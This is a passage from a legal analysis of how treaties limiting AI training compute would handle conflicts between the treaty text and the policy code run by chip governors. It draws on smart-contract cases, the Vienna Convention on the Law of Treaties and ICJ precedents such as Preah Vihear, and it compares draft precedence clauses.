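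BIP 50 acknowledges that the database setting had become an unknown rule about which blocks were valid. The rule was also inconsistent, because the number of locks a block needed could vary from one computer to another.

A governor could acquire a rule in much the same way. The counting method that Petrie and Aarne propose needs a list of roughly 30 megabytes for a run on a million chips. If one manufacturer's governors set aside only 20 megabytes, a run on 700,000 chips would overflow the list, and the governors might halt it however few operations it involved. In practice, the treaty would then have a limit on the number of chips that no state had proposed. Lawyers and engineers could read every line of the policy code without noticing the limit, because it would be in the memory settings.

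### A trade at 250 times the market price

In both cases, the users settled the matter themselves. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide what follows when automated systems make a deal that no person would have made.

Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and supplied most of its standing offers to buy and sell, using a program that took its prices from other exchanges. In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords but neglected to update the program to match, so the program could no longer read outside prices. Offers on the exchange became scarce. The exchange's software calculated that two customers who had traded with borrowed ether might be unable to repay, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available.

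That price was about 10 bitcoin for one ether, roughly 250 times the market rate. The offers came from B2C2, a trading firm whose director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed the price as a fallback for when the exchange had too few usable offers for the firm's software to calculate one. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate, it would have received about 12 bitcoin. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

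Quoine's user agreement described a filled order as "irreversible". In a separate risk statement on its website, Quoine warned that it might cancel a trade if its system produced an abnormal price. The court held that none of the documents gave Quoine a right to cancel. Evidently, a warning on a separate page is not enough to make a company's wording override its software.

Quoine also argued that the trades were a mistake. A court may set a contract aside if one side made a fundamental mistake about its terms and the other side knew. But no human on either side knew about these trades when they happened, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge mattered.

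The majority reasoned that because B2C2's software was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same inputs, any knowledge behind its offers had to come from its programmer, Boonen. They asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or ought to have known that only someone acting by mistake would ever accept the offer, and whether he was trying to exploit that. They also considered what he learned between writing the program and the trades, because otherwise a programmer could discover a mistake later and leave the software running to profit from it. According to the Singapore Law Review's summary, B2C2 had not contemplated such a situation, and neither knew nor ought to have known of the mistake. Quoine was therefore in breach of contract.

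Lord Mance dissented. He thought the majority's approach would in effect require Boonen to have known in advance that every trade at his fallback price must be an error. Mance would have asked what any reasonable trader would think on learning of the trades and the state of the market. Boonen's email to Quoine at 6:15 the next morning, about a "Major Quoine database breakdown", was useful evidence of that. Mance wrote that computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and that people who use them do not agree to accept the results of every malfunction. He would have let the reversal stand, partly because nobody else had acquired rights in the bitcoin and B2C2 would have lost only a windfall.

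The majority's best point against him is that the parties had chosen to trade without anyone checking the terms first, so a court that adds a check afterwards is changing their deal.

Singapore contract law doesn't bind states, but both tests are easy to apply to a treaty. Suppose a bug halves the governors' count, so that a forbidden run passes as legal. On Mance's approach, the recorded figure should not stand, because any competent engineer who compared it with the true count would recognise an error. The majority would ask what the programmers knew, and what the people running the chips learned before the run ended. A government that found the bug and secretly used it would have a weak case under either test.

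Mance's approach helps much less with an ambiguous term. If a run is under the limit only because the chips don't count repeated operations, competent engineers may disagree about whether there was an error.

### The American prosecutions

U.S. courts have faced the problem in criminal cases. Mango Markets was an exchange, run by smart contracts, where users could borrow against cryptocurrency they had deposited. In October 2022, Avraham Eisenberg traded with himself to drive up the price of MNGO, Mango's own token, and used his inflated position as collateral to withdraw about $110 million. He called this a legal trading strategy. In 2024, a jury convicted him of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud.

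In May 2025, Judge Arun Subramanian vacated Eisenberg's two commodities convictions and acquitted him of wire fraud, according to Bloomberg Law's *Crypto Trader’s Convictions Vacated in Mango Markets Fraud Case* (2025). The judge vacated the commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown enough connection between those crimes and the New York district where they brought the case. This reason was unrelated to code, and the ruling left prosecutors to decide whether to retry Eisenberg on those charges.

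The wire fraud ruling did depend on the software. The charge required a false representation, and the judge found that the evidence did not establish one. According to DL News' *Prosecutors appeal acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg*, he reasoned that Mango had no terms of service and that there was no evidence its "borrow" function obliged anyone to repay. In his view, the function could just as well have been labeled "access collateral". He also reasoned that Eisenberg had not misstated the value of his collateral, since the platform had measured it automatically.

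Prosecutors appealed, arguing in a December 2025 brief that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay. They also point to Mango's user guide, which required borrowers to pay interest and keep a measure of their collateral above zero until they had repaid the loan. They see nothing special about the algorithm, because banks also use software to approve loans, and people controlled Mango's software and could pause it, as they did after Eisenberg's trades.

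Of these cases, this one comes closest to a conflict between text and code. The code let a user with enough collateral take the money and never return it, but the word on the button and the guide both suggested a loan. The judge gave the word little weight because he found no terms that attached an obligation to it. A treaty would have such terms, so even if the acquittal survives the appeal, it offers little help to a developer who claims that any run the chips allow must be lawful.

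The ruling also fell short of a victory for "code is law" in how it treated trading on other platforms. WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025) points out that the court did not treat Mango's functions as relevant to that trading and judged it by its effect on the wider market. Similarly, a company that trained part of a model on unmonitored chips could not defend itself by pointing out that the governors had approved the rest.

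A New York jury considered a similar defence in the trial of Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, brothers accused of taking about $25 million from automated traders on Ethereum in roughly twelve seconds in April 2023. Prosecutors said the brothers sent a false digital signature to get early access to the traders' pending transactions and then altered them. The defence said they had outplayed predatory trading bots within the rules of the system. The jury could not agree, the judge declared a mistrial in November 2025, and prosecutors asked for a new trial. The mistrial did not settle whether a person can defraud a machine by sending it a message it is built to accept.

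### Whether code is ambiguous too

James Grimmelmann, an American law professor, argues in *All Smart Contracts Are Ambiguous* (2019) that code can have more than one meaning. "Code is law" owes much of its appeal to the opposite assumption, that code, unlike prose, has only one. A program's meaning depends on what each instruction in the programming language does, and that depends on programmers and users agreeing to run software that treats the instructions in the same way. If they stop agreeing, the program no longer has a single meaning. In July 2016, The DAO's code stayed the same, but the investors' claims under it came to depend on which version of Ethereum a person accepted.

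De Filippi and Hassan take the more common view that technical rules are highly formal and leave little or no room for ambiguity. The cases give this view considerable support. Nobody disputed how much ether had left The DAO or which instructions had moved it. In Eisenberg's case, people argued about the word "borrow", but not about what the borrow function did. Engineers who read a treaty limit of 10^24 FLOP differently can calculate different totals for the same training run. A published program, given the same inputs, would give them all the same total, though they could still disagree about whether it was correct under the treaty.

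But publishing code is not always enough. Bitcoin's code was public, and its users still missed the database limit. To get the full benefit, states would have to publish, or at least let each other inspect, everything that affects the result, including the memory settings and the software that translates the policy code into instructions for the governor.

Grimmelmann's argument matters most when the stakes are high enough for people to reconsider which software they run. Blockchain users usually have no reason to. An AI treaty would have high stakes from the start, and the community that gives its code meaning might consist of two governments.

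### Where the comparison with treaties fails

Quoine had the physical power to reverse the trades, and did, but B2C2 could still sue it and win because a court had jurisdiction over both companies. States often have no such court. The International Court of Justice can hear a case between two states only if both have accepted its jurisdiction, and many disputes never get there. The contract cases are therefore a better guide to how a judge might reason about faulty code than to whether any judge would hear the case.

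Users of a blockchain can also leave. When Ethereum split, each user could decide which software to run without anyone else's signature. The majority adopted the correction, and the minority kept the old rules. A locked chip would allow neither choice, because its governor needs the approvers' signatures for a correction and may block a chip that skips an update. A state that objected to the installed code could not choose different rules without breaking into the hardware.

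A treaty error might also take longer to fix than the Bitcoin one did. The miners who returned to the old version gave up the blocks they had added to the new ledger, but everyone with bitcoins wanted a single working ledger. A treaty error could help one state and hurt another. If over-enforcement stopped only one bloc's training runs, the other bloc would have a reason to delay the correction. But a few governments that agreed could sign new code in an afternoon, without having to persuade thousands of strangers to install it.

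Prosecutors in Eisenberg's case could argue that people controlled Mango's software and were able to pause it. That argument would be weaker for a governor designed so that no state could pause it alone. The Ethereum fork could restore the missing ether because ether exists only as entries in a ledger, but months of lost training time are much harder to give back.

None of these agreements contained a text that clearly took precedence over the code. The DAO's terms put the code first, Quoine's agreement made the software's trades irreversible, and Mango had no terms of service. These cases therefore leave open how a court would treat software that contradicted a binding text that had priority over it. Parties can avoid part of the uncertainty by choosing in advance which one governs, as the Law Commission of England and Wales has advised for contracts that combine prose and code.

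Software can also leave some decisions to people. Crafa describes Stipula, a programming language for legal contracts, in which the parties can name an outside authority when they make the agreement. In one example, a customer pays in advance to try a product. The customer must not publish the results during the trial, and the seller must answer questions within ten hours. The software can't check whether either side has kept these promises, so the authority supervises them for a tenth of the price. If either side breaks a promise, the authority can end the trial and send the remaining money to the injured side. If nobody acts before the deadline, the code returns the money to the customer and the product to the seller, so that neither stays locked in the contract.

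A governor could accept signed rulings from an interpretation body in a similar way. The states would have to give that body its key before they knew which of them would need a ruling, and the body could order only remedies already in the code.

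## What treaty law says if the parties have not chosen

If states sign a treaty without choosing whether its text or the policy code governs, general treaty law still applies. Most of its rules are in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which covers how to interpret a treaty, how to correct it and when a state can escape it. The convention has 119 parties, including China but not the United States. The US government still accepts much of it as customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states in general. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) also treats the convention's rules on interpretation as customary law. No court has applied any of these rules to code that enforces a treaty limit, so we have to infer their effect on policy code from cases about documents and maps.

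Suppose the example treaty doesn't define how to count operations, and the governors stop the 70-billion-parameter run because repeating the forward step brought its count to the limit of 10^24 FLOP. The company's government argues that repeated operations are not training, and that without them the run would have stayed under the limit. A rival government replies that the installed code counts them, as the states intended.

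### Using code to interpret the text

Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its terms their ordinary meaning in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The rival government has to fit the code into this process, and it could try to do so in five ways.

| Possible status of the code | Condition | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the treaty | The parties included it, for instance in an annex | It binds like any other provision |
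| Agreed with the treaty | All the parties agreed on it when they concluded the treaty, or some produced it then and the others accepted it as related | Interpreters must read the text together with it |
| Later agreement | The parties agreed afterwards that it shows how to interpret or apply the treaty | Interpreters must take it into account, though it need not be conclusive |
| Later practice | The parties' conduct in applying the treaty establishes that they agree on the meaning | The same, and more if the practice is clear, specific and repeated |
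| Evidence of a special meaning | A state proves that the parties intended a term to have an unusual meaning | The special meaning replaces the ordinary one for that term |

Code in an annex is treaty text, so a conflict between it and the main body is a conflict between two provisions of the same treaty. The convention has no general rule that the main body prevails. A lawyer defending the code would probably argue that a specific provision should prevail over a general one, and code is about as specific as a provision can be.

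Code will seldom qualify as something agreed alongside the treaty, because engineers will probably finish it long after the signing. A counting rule or a list of test cases could be ready in time. If all the parties accepted a test case in which repeated operations count, the rival government would have a strong argument for counting them, even if the treaty never mentioned repeated operations.

Whether approvers' signatures amount to a later agreement about the treaty's meaning depends on what the states formally consented to when they approved the code. The fullest guidance is in *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties*, a set of conclusions that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2018. The conclusions require a common understanding of the treaty's meaning that the parties are aware of and accept.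 An official who signs a large software update may know only that it passed its tests. The signature shows that the state agreed to let the chips run the code, but it is weak evidence that the state agreed to count repeated operations, unless a document attached to the update identified that choice.

The approvers may also be only some of the parties. If only five of a treaty's twenty parties are approvers, their signatures do not establish an agreement among all twenty.

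Later practice has a similar problem, because under the commission's conclusions the conduct has to come from a state exercising its public functions. A company that shortens its runs to stay within the governors' count is not interpreting the treaty for its government, but a government that certifies those counts to other states every year might be interpreting it. Its certificates would be stronger evidence of its interpretation if they stated that the totals included repeated operations. The commission also excludes practical arrangements, so states that agree to keep the existing code for six months while they negotiate have not accepted that the code interprets the treaty correctly.

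A special meaning is harder to prove. The engineers may have named a variable "training_flop" and included repeated operations in its total, but this only shows how the engineers used the term. The state relying on the special meaning would need evidence that the negotiators used the term the same way.

Some of that evidence might be usable under Article 32, which covers a treaty's preparatory work and the circumstances of its conclusion. Draft code, rejected counting rules and unadopted test cases could all be preparatory work if the negotiators exchanged them. An interpreter may use this material to confirm a meaning reached under Article 31, but may use it to determine the meaning only if Article 31 leaves the term ambiguous or obscure, or leads to a manifestly absurd or unreasonable result. If the negotiators rejected a proposal to leave out repeated operations, that helps the rival government.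 If they argued about it without resolving it, the record shows only that they disagreed. One delegation's private engineering notes should count for very little, because the other delegations never saw them.

Applying these rules takes judgment, which a program that adds up operations cannot exercise. *Treaty-Following AI* considers whether advanced AI agents could apply the rules.

### Whether code could be another language

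Treaties often exist in several languages, and the versions sometimes disagree. Article 33 covers these disagreements, and it might seem to cover policy code too if the code is treated as another language version.

Under Article 33 of the Vienna Convention, a translation is an authentic text (one with legal authority) only if the treaty provides for it or the parties agree to it. The Convention has authentic texts in Chinese, English, French, Russian and Spanish. A state can't rely on a German translation against any of those five, however good the translation is. Policy code that nobody has declared authentic has the same status as that translation.

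States could declare the code authentic, although Article 33 was almost certainly written with human languages in mind. All the authentic versions would then have equal authority unless the parties had chosen one to prevail. Interpreters would presume that the terms mean the same in each version. If applying Articles 31 and 32 did not remove a difference in meaning, they would have to adopt the meaning that best reconciles the versions, considering the treaty's object and purpose.

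The ICJ did this in *LaGrand*, decided in 2001. Arizona had sentenced two German brothers to death without telling them that they could contact their consulate. Germany sued the United States after Arizona executed one of them. On 3 March 1999, the ICJ ordered the United States to take all measures at its disposal to prevent the execution of the other brother, Walter LaGrand, until the court had decided the case. Arizona executed him the same day.

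The judges then had to decide whether such interim orders were binding. The French version of the ICJ's Statute referred to measures that "doivent être prises", or must be taken. The English version had "ought to be taken", which sounds more like advice. Both versions were authentic. The judges reasoned that the Statute exists to let the ICJ settle disputes by binding decisions, which it could not do if a party were free to destroy the rights in dispute while the case continued. They therefore held that the orders were binding.

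This worked because "ought" can express either advice or an obligation. The word "training" is similarly flexible, so an interpreter could reconcile it with code that counts repeated operations. But no reading of "10^24" could fit the double-counting bug, which stops runs at half that number. A judge would have to disregard either the number in the text or the behaviour of the code, and would have to choose between them based on the treaty's object and purpose. If the text and the code were both authentic and nothing showed that the states wanted a lower limit, the number would very likely prevail, though the governments would have caused the dispute by making the code authentic.

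### A map that prevailed over a treaty

The closest precedent for a technical error prevailing over a treaty concerns a temple on a cliff. In 1904 France, which controlled Cambodia's foreign relations, made a border treaty with Siam, now Thailand. The treaty set the border in the Dangrek mountains along the watershed, the line that separates ground draining one way from ground draining the other, and created a commission of French and Siamese officers to work out the border's exact course.

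The commission travelled along the range in December 1906 and sent Captain Oum to survey it. By the time the surveyors finished, early in 1907, the commission had held its last meeting and its French president was negotiating another treaty. The commission's minutes contain no decision about this part of the border.

Siam lacked the means to make modern maps, so it asked French officers to make them, and they completed eleven in 1907. One of these maps showed the temple of Preah Vihear in Cambodia. *Dissenting Opinion of Sir Percy Spender* (1962) cited expert evidence that the mapmakers had drawn the watershed correctly from the map's contour lines, but that those lines were wrong.

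The Siamese government received fifty sets of the maps in 1908 and raised no objection. Prince Damrong, the interior minister, thanked the French and asked for fifteen more sets for provincial governors. In 1930 he visited the temple, where a French official received him under a French flag, and Siam did not protest. Siam's own survey in 1934–35 found that the map line differed from the watershed, yet its survey department produced a map in 1937 that showed the temple in Cambodia. In 1947, Thailand complained to an international commission about several parts of the border, but not the part at the temple. France sent notes in 1949 and 1950 about Thai keepers at the temple, and Thailand did not answer them. Thailand first questioned the map in 1958, in talks with newly independent Cambodia, which took the dispute to the ICJ the next year.

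Nine of the twelve judges in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear (Cambodia v. Thailand)* (1962) found for Cambodia. They accepted Thailand's argument that the map had no binding force when the French officers produced it, because the commission had never approved it. But they held that Siam (now Thailand) had to react within a reasonable time if it disagreed with the map. Since it did not, it had acquiesced, meaning that others could infer its acceptance from its silence when it could and should have spoken.

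The majority reasoned that the map had become part of the treaty settlement because both governments had accepted it as the result of the work that the treaty required. Where the map line departed from the watershed, the governments' interpretation caused it "to prevail over the relevant clause of the treaty". The judges also reasoned that states fix borders to achieve stability and finality, which they could never have if either side could reopen the line whenever someone found an inaccuracy. The majority did not decide where the true watershed ran.

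They added that Thailand could no longer deny its acceptance in any case. It had enjoyed the treaty's benefits for fifty years, including a stable border, while France and then Cambodia relied on its acceptance. This is preclusion, which English-speaking lawyers usually call estoppel. Unlike acquiescence, it requires the other side to have relied on what a state said or did.

Spender thought the majority was "redrafting the Treaty of 1904" rather than interpreting it. France and Siam had agreed on the watershed, and he saw no evidence that they had ever agreed to replace it with whatever line appeared on a map. He also found no preclusion. In his view, preclusion requires one state to make a clear and unequivocal representation, and another to be entitled to rely on it and to do so, to its own harm or the first state's benefit. France had relied on its own surveyors. If anything, Siam had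 relied on France, which knew that Siam could not check the work.

In his dissenting opinion, Wellington Koo (1962) doubted that anyone would have noticed the mistake. The map's scale was 1:200,000, so the 500 metres between the line and the temple area took up 2.5 millimetres, and the temple's symbol was hidden among contour lines. The majority had concluded that nobody responsible for checking the map could have missed the temple's position. Wellington Koo also argued that the Siamese experts who later helped to standardise the place names had no duty to verify the border. He and Spender thought Siam had kept quiet partly because it feared that a protest would give France an excuse to take more land.

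The dissenters have the better argument about what Siam's officials probably knew in 1908. Siam's silence after its own survey is harder to excuse, although fear of France may explain some of it.

Even this judgment did not bring the finality that the majority valued. Cambodia and Thailand returned to court over what it covered, and the International Court of Justice's *Request for Interpretation of the Judgment of 15 June 1962* (2013) awarded Cambodia the whole promontory on which the temple stands. Thailand also complained that Cambodia was relying on a revised version of the map, not the one the judges had used in 1962. Digital signatures would at least prevent a similar dispute over versions of the code.

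### Years of silence about faulty code

Suppose all the approvers sign code with the double-counting bug, publish it, and let chips stop training runs at 5 × 10^23 for ten years. One government finds the bug in the third year, tells nobody, and keeps certifying the official totals. In the tenth year it demands the full 10^24 that the treaty permits.

Its rivals could argue, much as Cambodia did, that the government had asked technical experts to turn a general rule into an exact one, received the result and used it for years after learning that it was wrong. Their evidence might even be better than Cambodia's in 1962, because every approver would have signed the policy code. The *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Moreno Quintana* objected that the map in that case had no date and that neither the experts nor the parties had signed it.

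But the case against acquiescence is stronger. Anyone who looks in the right place can see a line on a map, while a bug in the messages between chips may show up only when someone repeats the count by another method. Silence before the third year should therefore be weak evidence of consent. A court might still presume that a government with capable engineers had understood code it signed, as the ICJ presumed that Siam's ministers had understood the map.

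The need for finality is weaker too. People build homes, roads and army posts around a border, but a FLOP limit governs future training runs, and the parties will probably have to revise it as technology changes. A government whose chips enforce the lower limit can't show its disagreement by training up to the higher one, so its compliance is poor evidence of consent. It can still protest, however, and if it doesn't, the rivals would rely on its silence.

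The commission's 2018 conclusions support the same view. Under them, silence can amount to acceptance when circumstances call for a reaction. But they also presume that states applying a treaty intend to interpret it, not to amend it, and they note that states have not generally recognised a power to amend treaties through practice. Ten years of counting repeated operations could settle what "training" means, because the word allows that reading. Changing 10^24 to 5 × 10^23 would take much more. The Temple majority avoided this difficulty by describing the map as an interpretation of the treaty settlement, but Spender disputed that description.

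The outcome could also depend on who issued the code. According to the International Law Commission, a state's silence should not be presumed to mean that it accepts an interpretation by an expert treaty body, whose members serve in a personal capacity. If such a body published the policy code, a government that ignored the code would be less likely to be treated as having accepted its interpretation of the treaty than one that signed it.

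A government that finds a bug can easily protest by sending the other parties a note that identifies the version of the code, explains how it departs from the text and states that running the code does not mean accepting the departure. The note should come from someone who speaks for the state. Thailand pointed to what its local officials had done around the temple, but the ICJ gave more weight to the consistent attitude of the central authorities. A national laboratory's private recount would be a poor substitute for a protest if the foreign ministry kept certifying the official figures.

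The same advice applies when a bug favours a rival. A government that has knowingly let runs of 1.8 × 10^24 pass for years will have trouble objecting to them later, even if the legal limit has not changed.

### Why a bug is not quite a treaty error

The convention also has rules for mistakes, and at first sight a bug should fit one of them.

Article 79 covers errors in the text of a treaty, such as 10^23 where the negotiators had agreed on 10^24. Such an error can be as small as one letter. In at least one digital copy, an unofficial summary of the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Temple of Preah Vihear (Merits)* (1962) has "not precluded" where the judgment has "now precluded", which reverses the ruling on Thailand. If states agree that a treaty contains such an error, they can correct it. The depositary, the government or organisation that keeps the original treaty,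 can also propose a correction and make it if nobody objects within a set time. The corrected text normally replaces the defective one from the beginning.

Article 79 covers errors in treaty text, so it doesn't apply to a bug in ordinary policy code. If the parties had made the code an annex or an authentic version of the treaty, Article 79 could apply, and it expressly covers authentic versions that don't match. But the states would still have to agree that there was an error. If one of them defended the code's result as the right reading, the dispute would be about interpretation instead. The procedure also doesn't match how the chips are updated, because a legal correction can take effect if nobody objects, while new code still needs the approvers' signatures.

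Article 48 lets a state invoke an error to invalidate its consent to a treaty if the error concerned a fact or situation that the state assumed to exist when the treaty was concluded, and if that assumption was an essential basis of its consent. A bug in the original code might qualify, since a government could argue that it joined only because it believed the governors would allow training up to 10^24. A bug in a later update can't qualify, because it did not exist when the state joined.

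That argument fails if the state contributed to the error or had notice of a possible one. A government would therefore struggle to make it if its engineers had helped to write the code or its own tests had produced strange totals. In 1962, the ICJ also ruled out a plea of error by a state that could have avoided the mistake. Article 48 omits that rule, which matters for published code because a sufficiently careful reader could have found almost any bug in it.

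The larger problem with pleading error is that a successful plea removes the state's consent to the treaty. That does little for a government that wants its chips to count correctly, although it might help one that wants to leave the treaty.

### The default

The treaty text therefore prevails over the policy code unless the parties made the code authoritative or accepted its result so clearly, and for so long, that the legal position changed. A company's government has to show that the text, correctly interpreted, permits the run. It doesn't have to show that the code contains a bug, but the other parties may use the code as evidence against its interpretation.

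The run that the double-counting bug stopped at 5 × 10^23 should be an easy case, because the number in the treaty is clear and nobody agreed to halve it. The run with the repeated operations is a much closer case. "Training run above 10^24 FLOP" can reasonably include everything the chips do, so a specification that the parties accepted, or several years of consistent certificates, could decide the case in favour of the code's count. The text would still prevail, but it would be interpreted to include the repeated operations.

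## Writing the clause that says which version prevails

States that don't want to rely on the default rules of treaty law can add a precedence clause to the treaty. The clause can be a single sentence, and states have at least five options for writing it.

| Clause | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Text-first | "If the policy code and the text of this treaty give different results, the text prevails, and every approver shall promptly sign code that conforms to it." |
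| Code-first | "A training run complies with this treaty if, and only if, the policy code in force at the time allows it." |
| Equal authority | "The text and the policy code are equally authentic, and an interpreter shall adopt the meaning that best reconciles them in the light of the treaty's purpose." |
| Divided | "The policy code determines how many operations the chips performed, and the text determines which operations count and all other questions." |
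| Presumption | "The parties shall treat the policy code's result as correct until the interpretation body decides otherwise." |

The text-first clause mostly confirms the default, but it adds a duty to sign a correction. The clause also makes it harder for a government to argue, as Cambodia did about its map, that years of silence have let the technical version prevail.

### One blocked run under five clauses

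In the earlier example of the 70-billion-parameter run, the chips repeat the whole forward step, which raises the total from 9.24 × 10^23 operations to 1.23 × 10^24. The governors stop the run at 10^24 operations, about 81% of the way through. The company's government wants the run to finish, and a rival government wants it to stay stopped.

Under all five clauses, the chips stay blocked until the approvers sign new code or the named authority approves the run. So the clause determines only whether the block is lawful and who must act. For comparison, the table also includes the double-counting bug, which would stop a run without repeats at a true total of 5 × 10^23.

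| Clause | Repeated forward step | Double-counting bug | Who has to act | The block in the meantime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text-first | Undecided until someone interprets "training" | The company's government wins | The approvers, if the text permits the run | Unlawful if the text permits the run |
| Code-first | The rival wins | The rival wins | The company's government, by seeking approval or new code | Lawful |
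| Equal authority | The rival probably wins | The company's government very likely wins | The approvers, if the reconciled meaning permits the run | Unlawful if the reconciled meaning permits the run |
| Divided | Undecided until someone interprets "training" | The rival wins, unless the clause allows a recount | The approvers, if the text permits the run | Unlawful if the text permits the run |
| Presumption | The rival wins until a ruling | The rival wins until a ruling, which should be easy to get | The company's government, by bringing the case | Lawful until the ruling |

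A text-first clause helps the company less than it may expect. It deals with the bug but doesn't settle what the text means. The company's government would still have to persuade an interpreter that "training" excludes the repeated operations.

The code-first clause settles both cases at once, but in the second it lowers the legal limit to 5 × 10^23 operations, which nobody proposed. The clause can also raise the limit. If the code counts only half the operations, a run of 1.8 × 10^24 is legal, and other states' only recourse is to persuade every approver to sign a fix, including any that benefits from the bug.

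Making the treaty's text and the code "equally authentic" favours the code whenever the text is vague. For example, if the text could mean either that repeated operations count or that they don't, and the code counts them, then counting them is the only reading that fits both versions. Negotiators who accept equal authority to avoid a quarrel can therefore expect to lose most arguments about ambiguous terms to whoever wrote the specification.

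The divided clause has to specify which questions the code governs and which the text governs. If it said only that code governs "arithmetic" and text governs "judgement", each government could argue that its preferred version governs repeated operations, because adding them up is arithmetic but deciding whether to add them is judgement. The wording in the table avoids that dispute, but it makes the code's count final, even though an incorrect count is the easiest kind of error to prove. The clause therefore needs an exception for errors that engineers from both sides can reproduce.

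A presumption clause makes the company's government bring the case and wait for a decision. That may be tolerable when the dispute is over a report that the government can contest, but it is much harder on a company when its chips stand idle. If rulings take a year, the company may abandon a run that the treaty permitted.

### Whether code or text should come first

A company can test its plans against published code before spending any money. In the example, it would have learned that repeated operations count, and could have bought enough memory to avoid them and finished at 9.24 × 10^23. Asking lawyers what "training" means would have given it less certainty.

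Code also computes the same total for the same run, whether the state is powerful or weak. When the text governs, a state with more lawyers and leverage may get its reading accepted more often. A government can also change its reading years after signing, as the Reagan administration did with the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1985, and may not announce the change. To change the code, it needs the other approvers' signatures, and the new version leaves a record.

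A defender of the text would reply that publishing code doesn't make its results predictable. The DAO's terms gave priority to its code, which investors could read, yet the withdrawals still surprised almost all of them. The same code can also affect countries unequally. Companies whose chips have less memory have to repeat more operations, so a rule that counts repeats would restrict a country with older or weaker chips more. And an engineer may have quietly reinterpreted the treaty before the code is signed, by choosing to count the repeats without any minister noticing.

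The best argument for putting the text first is that people can interpret it in cases nobody foresaw. If a hardware failure forces the company to repeat part of its run, a simple counter will still stop the run at 10^24, while an interpreter can consider why the limit exists and may conclude that the lost work shouldn't count.

The need for legislative approval is the other reason to let the treaty's wording prevail. In the United States, two-thirds of the senators present have to agree before the president can ratify a treaty. They can debate whether 10^24 is the right limit, but very few could judge a governor's firmware, and the firmware would change after they had voted. If the code prevailed, the officials who sign updates could change the country's obligations without going back to the legislature.

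Someone who favours the code can answer that rivals disagree about the treaty's purpose, and that each will find the purpose that suits its own companies. For unforeseen cases, the approvers can sign new code or the authority can approve the run. Legislatures already accept treaties with technical parts that change later, such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has a simpler procedure for administrative and technical changes to its annexes. That reply is fair for a correction to the counter's memory settings, but weaker for a decision about what counts as training, which could make a run legal or illegal.

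The treaty's text has the stronger claim to govern where its meaning is clear, because legislatures that approved a figure of 10^24 did not agree to half that figure. The code's claim is stronger when a term is ambiguous, provided the governments knew which reading the code used when they signed. A presumption clause can accommodate both claims, but only if the states can agree on a body to interpret the treaty and that body works quickly.

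### How existing law handles the choice

Contract lawyers have had to consider the same choice for smart contracts. The government asked the Law Commission of England and Wales, an independent body that recommends legal reforms, whether existing law could handle them. The commission concluded that it could without new legislation, but wrote on Oxford Law Blogs (2021) that judges would need to develop the law step by step in areas including interpretation.

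The Law Commission's *Smart legal contracts* (2021) says a judge should ask what a coded term would mean to a "reasonable coder", a reasonable person who understands code. The law firm Slaughter and May (2021) explains that this differs from asking what the code meant to a functioning computer. A computer executes the code, bugs included, so under the second test no bug could ever depart from the contract. A reasonable coder might look at the program that records 3,000 operations as 5,000 and conclude that whoever wrote it meant it to count each operation once.

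A code-first clause might therefore leave more room for argument than its supporters want. If a treaty made the code authoritative and a tribunal adopted this test, governments could call experts to testify that the code means something other than what it does. The Law Commission expects such experts to help a court much as translators do with a foreign-language contract. Drafters who want the chips' output to be final should refer to the result the code produces, as the code-first clause in the table does with the word "allows".

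The commission also advises the parties to settle several questions in the contract. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2022), one is whether the code both defines and performs the obligations or only performs them. Another is which version takes precedence if a term appears in both prose and code and the two conflict. For a treaty, the question about the code's role comes first. If the governors only carry out obligations that the text defines, a wrong count is bad performance, and nobody needs to interpret the code.

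The commission also suggests that parties keep plain-language aids to interpretation, such as a term sheet or a description of the business process. Notes beside the counting choices in a treaty's specification would serve the same purpose, because an expert could tell from them whether the programmers meant to count repeated operations or forgot to exclude them.

In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, issued a Model Law on Automated Contracting for countries to adopt. It covers contracts that automated systems form or perform, so it would not apply to a treaty, but several of its rules deal with problems that governors could cause. In its guide to the law, UNCITRAL (2025) notes that code that performs a contract does not always express its terms, which are often set out elsewhere.

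Anyone who uses an automated system normally bears the risk of what it does. Article 8 of the Model Law makes an exception when the party responsible for an action could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. The other party then cannot rely on the action. The article covers programming errors as well as systems that work as designed but produce a surprising result.

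Suppose a treaty had a similar rule and the double-counting bug made a country's governors report a legal run of 6 × 10^23 as 1.2 × 10^24. The country could not reasonably have expected that report, and a rival whose engineers had found the bug would know this, so the rival could not use the report as proof of a breach. But the rule would not help the company whose chips repeat the forward step. If the code was published, the company's government could have expected the count and would not meet the first condition.

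A false certificate of compliance needs a different rule. If the code halves the count and a run of 1.8 × 10^24 passes as legal, the country is relying on a certificate from its own chips, while Article 8 only stops a party from relying on someone else's system. Article 10 fits better because it prevents a party from escaping the consequences of breaking a rule solely because it used an automated system. UNCITRAL intends this to cover breaches of contract too. Under a treaty with this rule, a government could not excuse the run just because the governors on its chips had allowed it.

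Both articles assume that somebody is responsible for the automated system, but with a governor it is hard to say who. Under the Model Law, the parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who is responsible. Otherwise it is whoever uses the system for the purpose in question, and UNCITRAL lists factors such as who deployed it, who controls its settings and who benefits. These factors conflict for a governor, because a company deploys it in its own country but the approvers jointly control the code. The treaty should therefore say which of them is responsible for a false report.

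Article 8 is optional for countries that adopt the Model Law, and it gives way to whatever the parties have agreed. UNCITRAL gives the example of trading platforms whose rules let them reverse erroneous trades. It is also working with the European Law Institute on standard contract terms because legislation will probably take time, according to the institute's *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*. A treaty is already an agreement, so its drafters can write such a rule into it.

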